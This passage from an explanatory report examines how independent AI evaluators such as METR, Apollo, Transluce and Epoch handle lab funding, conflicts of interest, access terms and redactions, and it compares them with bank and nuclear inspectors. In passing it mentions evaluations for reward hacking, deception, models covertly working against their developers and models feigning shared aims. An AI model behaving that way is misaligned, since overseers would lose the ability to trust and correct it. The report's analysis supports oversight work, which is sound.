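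Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's funding for the first six weeks, and the new line about it left out the most important fact, that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. This became widely known only in January 2025, after a self-described Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known of OpenAI's role. Some of them might have refused to take part if they had known.

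Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Epoch later said OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.

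There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the score but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. This result doesn't prove cheating, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

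Full disclosure in November would have let the mathematicians make an informed choice and warned readers to treat OpenAI's score with caution, but it could not have shown whether the score was real. Epoch's better remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Suppose a model could honestly solve 10% of such problems, but its developer raised its score to 25% by training it on the known ones. It would solve about five of the 50 held-out problems, rather than the 12 or 13 expected from a true score of 25%. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A holdout set of this size would catch cheating that raised a score enough to make news, but it would miss a small increase, such as from 10% to 13%.

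Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they started work. When it built a harder tier of the benchmark in 2025, again with OpenAI's money, it disclosed the funding and withheld 20 of the problems from OpenAI. Other evaluators should copy both steps and refuse any contract that stops them from naming the funder, because a disclosure policy doesn't work if the funder can suspend it.

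### What happens when people disclose a conflict

Disclosure is supposed to let readers correct for possible bias. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by having students guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars closely suggested a figure to them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The jars held about $18 on average.

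| What the adviser was paid for | Did the guesser know? | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers who were paid for high guesses exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the payments, raising their advice by $4. Those guessers discounted the advice by only about $2.70 more than guessers who didn't know, so their guesses rose too. The average guess after disclosure was close to the truth only because people tended to guess too low to begin with. Individual guesses were less accurate after disclosure, and the guessers earned less.

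Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and they may feel entitled to be biased once they have warned the other person. After disclosing that Halden paid for its work, an AI evaluator might likewise feel less obliged to describe a borderline result in the harsher of two fair ways.

But the experiment used students who advised strangers and had no reputation to protect, whereas professional evaluators have to work in the same field for years. Sunita Sah, a researcher on conflicts of interest, later found that disclosure could make advisers less biased when it reminded them of a professional duty to put the client first. The coin experiment is therefore a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but it doesn't show that disclosure makes AI evaluators worse.

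Readers can also overreact to disclosures. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American doctors short summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and who had paid for it. The doctors distinguished more rigorous trials from less rigorous ones, but they also marked down industry-funded trials of the same quality. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high (0.52) when a company had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, had. If 50% of doctors would prescribe a drug after a government-funded trial, that ratio implies that about 34% would do so after an identical company-funded trial.

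The discount was about the same for the best trials as for the worst, even though a careful sponsored trial deserves more trust than a careless one. If readers discount both equally, the sponsor gains less by paying for careful work. An AI lab could likewise see little point in paying for a demanding evaluation if the public will dismiss it anyway.

Expert readers sometimes don't adjust for disclosed conflicts at all. In a trial published in 2019, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and two colleagues showed some peer reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* the conflict disclosures for the manuscripts they were reviewing and withheld them from others. Across nearly 1,500 manuscripts, the disclosures did not significantly change reviewers' ratings, even when authors had reported conflicts. Most of these reviewers presumably knew that industry money can affect research, but they had no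 good way to tell how much it had affected a particular paper.

A simple calculation shows why this is hard. Suppose half of all new models are safe enough to release. A strict evaluator gives reassuring reports on 90% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones, so its reassuring reports are right 90% of the time. A lenient evaluator gives them on 90% of the safe models and 30% of the dangerous ones, so its reassuring reports are right only 75% of the time. A minister who learns that Halden paid the evaluator still doesn't know whether to use 90% or 75%. She needs the evaluator's record, a second test or access to the evidence.

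Disclosure may do more good before a conflict arises. Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they had to disclose it. This is probably the best argument for AEF-1's checklist. An evaluator that must publish every job talk and every large donor may decide that some aren't worth the embarrassment. For the same reason, disclosure helps least with ties that people can't avoid, such as a field's dependence on the labs for access.

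### Which ties call for more than disclosure

Disclosure can be enough for a tie to an AI company if the tie is small, readers know its size, and they can check the work in some other way. When readers can't check the work, as with most of the evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic, evaluators should use a stricter rule for the same tie. Recusal makes sense when only one person has the conflict and a colleague can take over. When the conflict affects the whole organisation, the evaluator should end the tie or refuse the work.

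| Tie | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Free computing credits from the lab | Disclose the value |
| A job or consultancy at the lab that ended one to four years ago | Disclose |
| A major donor who owns shares in the lab or a rival | Disclose the stake and the donor's share of the budget |
| A rival's minority stake in the evaluator | Disclose, and let another evaluator give the overall verdict |
| A job at the lab that ended within the past year | Recuse the person |
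| Current job talks with the lab | Recuse the person |
| A spouse, sibling or other close relative with a senior post or a large shareholding at the lab | Recuse the person |
| Control of the evaluator by the lab or a rival | Prohibit |
| Shares in the lab owned by the evaluator itself | Prohibit |
| Pay that depends on the findings | Prohibit |
| A contract that hides the funder or what it can see | Prohibit |

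The one-year limit on former employees is a compromise, close to the limit Congress imposed on auditors who move to a client's management. A longer ban would be safer if evaluators had more people to choose from. The field could lengthen the ban as it grows, as Uuk proposed for the EU's experts.

Someone other than the person with the conflict should decide whether that person steps aside, and for senior staff it should be someone outside the organisation. If an evaluator has three specialists, recusing one may leave nobody who understands the lab's systems. The evaluator should then borrow a specialist from another evaluator or postpone the assessment. If it can do neither, the conflicted specialist could still run tests that a colleague can repeat, but should not help judge whether the lab's models are safe.

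## Can an evaluator be independent if the company controls access and future jobs?

An evaluator could follow every rule in that table, take no money from the labs and still depend on them. It can't test a model that a lab hasn't released unless the lab gives it access, and the lab can later withdraw that access. The lab may also be where the evaluator's staff most want to work next.

Evaluators don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels its reports on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement", and its reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "Partnership". The leading American labs keep their best models on their own servers, so METR has to ask them for access.

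Evaluators also have to ask for more access than they used to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a lab is using a model internally, and many depend on how well the lab monitors it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. The argument is sound, but an evaluator that relies on this access loses more if the lab withdraws it.

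### How the need for access affected a METR report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, but each could redact non-public information about itself and leave partway through without anyone announcing it. METR stands by its conclusions, but writes that its need for strong working relationships with the companies led it to offer the silent exit and to contest relatively few redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

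Leaving out a weak claim is good practice, as long as the evaluator is equally strict about claims that flatter the company. Letting a company withdraw without telling readers is harder to defend, because they can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left when its results looked bad. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether it treats them alike.

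The hope of a job affects individual evaluators more than their organisation. Suppose Halden would pay an evaluator $500,000 a year more than her nonprofit does, for four years, and a harsh report would cut her chance of getting the job from 20% to 10%. The report would cost her $200,000 in expected income, even though her employer takes nothing from Halden. She may never think in these terms, but she can know Halden hires people like her even if it never mentions a job.

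### The terms of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators in that autumn, on different terms. The table uses what the companies and evaluators have made public.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six METR staff, with no announced end date | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Close to an employee's | A scope agreed with each assessor |
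| Who pays | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies tokens, equipment and workspace | METR and Transluce take no fee; what Apollo and Goodfire receive is not publicly known |
| Choice of staff | Anthropic's role is not publicly known | OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
| Who can end it | No public limit on Anthropic's power to do so | No public limit on OpenAI's power to do so |
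| After a harsh report | No public guarantee of continued access | No public guarantee of continued access |

METR's arrangement is more generous. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six METR employees publish, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they can use the company's internal tools. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and in October it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

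Redaction can work much like a veto. When Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of its AI research, it said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. That is a reasonable aim for a company that says the race is moving too fast, but the cuts also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given cut served. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions freely. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure this kind of access produces useful results. At a minimum, someone outside both organisations should be able to read the full report. A public body with security clearance could do that without publishing anything.

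OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce itself says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose). They can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning.

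Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to grant reasonable requests. Every evaluator should insist on publishing this information. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of the managers, but it is still part of OpenAI's governing structure.

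The most damaging term bars Transluce from publishing the results of any tests it runs on models OpenAI has not released, although the board committee will get the full findings. As with the report on Halden's model, the public learns only about the version for sale.

OpenAI's power to approve staff could also weaken an evaluator's independence. A lab has good reason to screen for security risks, but it could use the same power to keep out the people best able to find problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency lets countries refuse individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. A contract could specify the only grounds on which a lab may refuse someone and let the evaluator publish how many people were refused.

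The other three assessors have different jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects their terms:

- **Apollo** will examine whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask it to cut confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run and the agreed access, it sets its own priorities.
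- **Goodfire** will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to evaluation. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. An evaluator's owners have far more at stake than a fee if they might sell their company to the lab it evaluates. Goodfire's refusal suggests that its owners aren't eager to sell, but they could change their minds.

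Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish facts that only OpenAI's employees know.

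Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an evaluator's right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Readers who know what an evaluator couldn't see can at least avoid reading too much into what it doesn't report. But the right helps only if evaluators are willing to use it, and all of OpenAI's assessors may want to be invited back. Transluce takes no fee, but it and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, and Transluce could lose that opportunity by annoying OpenAI.

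### What happened after critical reports

The record so far is short and mixed. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about its use of models. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such surveys are hard to get. Five months later Anthropic gave METR much wider access.

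This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism of its reasoning. It is weaker evidence of how the company would react to a finding that it should delay a profitable model. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and throwing out its best-known critic would have looked terrible.

OpenAI also brought METR back after METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. But in October OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, by Korbak's account, the company cited how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, so outsiders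 can't judge which account is right.

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. The three researchers wrote that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to speak openly. If they are right, METR would learn less even if OpenAI treated it well. Korbak and Balesni had previously worked for evaluators, Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo, so an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI may remember what happened to them.

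### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum had tried to settle the terms in advance. Its open letter of 18 September, with more than 100 signatories, sets five minimum conditions for embedded evaluators:

1. Evaluators are independent of the lab, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
2. Each lab admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
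3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the lab's board. The lab may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only for a limited time.
4. The lab can't retaliate over unflattering findings or reasonable methods. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding they can count on even after a harsh report.
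5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Several others run evaluators that would get more work if labs accepted the letter's conditions, but those conditions would also bind the evaluators.

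Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to meeting the fifth condition. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce falls short of it, according to Transluce, and the ban on publishing results about internal models violates the third. Neither lab has publicly guaranteed that it will meet the fourth.

The fourth condition is the most important because the others fail without it. An evaluator with excellent access and full editorial control may not make full use of either if it expects to lose both. METR's donations meet half of the condition, since Anthropic can't cut them off. A lab that pays its evaluator fees could deposit the full cost of a fixed term with a third party before work starts. If Halden's evaluator cost $6 million a year, Halden would deposit $18 million for three years and get none of it back if it ended the work early. The lab could also promise in writing not to sue over anything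 the evaluator publishes in good faith after the agreed redaction process.

Neither step would guarantee access. A funded evaluator that can't get into the building has money and nothing to evaluate.

### Gyges's case against METR

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges answers the title question with one word, "No." The essay appeared in mid-September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms. It objects to METR's social ties, size, lack of authority, free tokens and indirect links to Coefficient Giving's money.

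Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges also points to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR split off, and some of METR's staff used to work at Coefficient. Paul Christiano, whose marriage to one of METR's investigators drew complaints, founded the Alignment Research Center.

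Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges after one audit partner became too close a friend of a client's finance chief and another had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accountant. The rule concerns the people on the audit and their supervisors, so it wouldn't disqualify METR as a whole, but it would require METR to keep anyone with a close tie to Anthropic off the team there. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. METR should do so, because a review would cost little and would address the criticism better than another disclosure.

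The objection that METR is too small to evaluate Anthropic is weaker. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. But in 2012 the main American bank regulator had about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan Chase, which employed about 260,000 people, or one examiner for every 4,000 employees. At that ratio, six evaluators could cover a company of 24,000. Evaluators are still scarce across the field. METR lists 27 technical staff, and the Anthropic team takes up more than a fifth of them. METR has also promised two assessments at OpenAI.

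The last objection is the strongest, though Gyges considers it the least important. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they cause too much trouble, whereas a company can't opt out of oversight that the law requires. Anthropic has announced nothing since then that resolves this problem.

METR's defenders have two main replies. One is that expertise is scarce, as labs and safety officials told Curi. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Most people who understand this have worked at a lab or with someone who has. Scarcity is a good reason to hire former lab employees, but it doesn't explain why an evaluator should share a building with current ones.

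The other reply is that METR discloses its ties, including a team member's job talks with Anthropic. Gyges credits METR with candour, and much of the case against METR rests on METR's own statements. Critics comparing METR with a less open contractor should remember that an evaluator that hid its ties would have given Gyges less to write about. It is fair to criticise Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, but Gyges goes too far in calling it "a malicious lie", since Amodei has also asked for a law on embedded evaluators.

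### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

American regulators have placed staff inside banks and nuclear plants for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners at the largest ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

| Feature | Bank examiners | Nuclear resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Could a contract supply it? |
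|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Federal agency, funded by fees on banks | Federal agency, funded mostly by industry fees | Nonprofit, funded mostly by donations | No |
| Right of entry | By law | By law | By Anthropic's permission | Only in part |
| Rotation | Lead examiners, after about five years | After at most seven years at a site | No publicly known limit | Yes |
| Job at the company afterwards | One-year ban for senior examiners | General federal limits | No publicly known ban | In part |
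| Power to stop the company | Yes | Yes | None | Unlikely |
| Findings | Mostly secret | Mostly public | Public, after redactions | Yes |

Both agencies get most of their money from the companies they inspect, but the companies can't choose the inspectors or send them away. The nuclear rules are especially close to what AI evaluators want. A plant must give resident inspectors free office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Anthropic also gives METR access and desks, but it does so voluntarily.

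Congress created the one-year ban for bank examiners in response to a scandal at Riggs Bank, which had held accounts for Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. A Senate investigation reported in 2004 that the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering, and had later taken a senior job there. The ban stops senior examiners from working for a bank within a year of leaving the government if they had recently been in charge of examining it. An examiner who is discussing a job with a bank must also stay out of any matter that affects it, and breaking that rule can be a crime.

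These systems still fail. The 65 examiners at JPMorgan did not prevent the "London Whale" trades, which lost the bank at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The bank had stopped sending them some regular reports on the unit responsible, and they had not noticed. Examiners can also become deferential. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs as an examiner, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true. Legal powers alone would not make an embedded AI evaluator tough, because people who work beside a company's staff every day come to see things the way the staff do. Rotating evaluators helps with that, and a private evaluation organization could start doing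 it immediately.

METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, who must keep nearly everything they find confidential. A bank's customers don't learn how examiners rated it. METR publishes its findings, even if Anthropic cuts some of the evidence, so outsiders can criticise both METR and Anthropic.

### What a contract can copy and what needs a law

Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Until a legislature sets some, contracts will have to fill the gap. A good contract would set a fixed term, list the systems the evaluator can use, require the evaluator to rotate its staff, and allow redactions only on named grounds and until a set date. It would also make the lab announce and explain any early termination, as listed companies must when they dismiss an auditor. The lab and the evaluator should publish the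 contract so that outsiders don't have to piece together its terms from announcements.

A contract gives much weaker protection for the evaluator's access. If Halden shut out its evaluator, a court would probably order it to pay damages, not to let the evaluator back in. Halden might be willing to pay $18 million to keep a dangerous finding secret for six months. Only a law can impose a serious penalty for refusing access, such as a ban on releasing the model, and only a public authority can punish a lab that misleads its evaluator.

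Limits on later jobs are also hard to set by private agreement. OpenAI has included cooling-off periods in its protocols. But California, where most of the labs are based, generally voids contracts that stop people from taking a job, and antitrust law restricts agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff. A lab could still adopt its own policy of not recruiting anyone who has evaluated it in the past year, and publish any exceptions. A statute like the one for bank examiners would be firmer and apply to every lab.

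The lab's employees most need legal protection, because they are not parties to its contract with the evaluator. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to people with power inside the company, but it doesn't mention private evaluators. Legislators could extend that protection to reports made to evaluators that a state agency has approved. A researcher in Korbak's position would then know before the conversation whether the law protected him.
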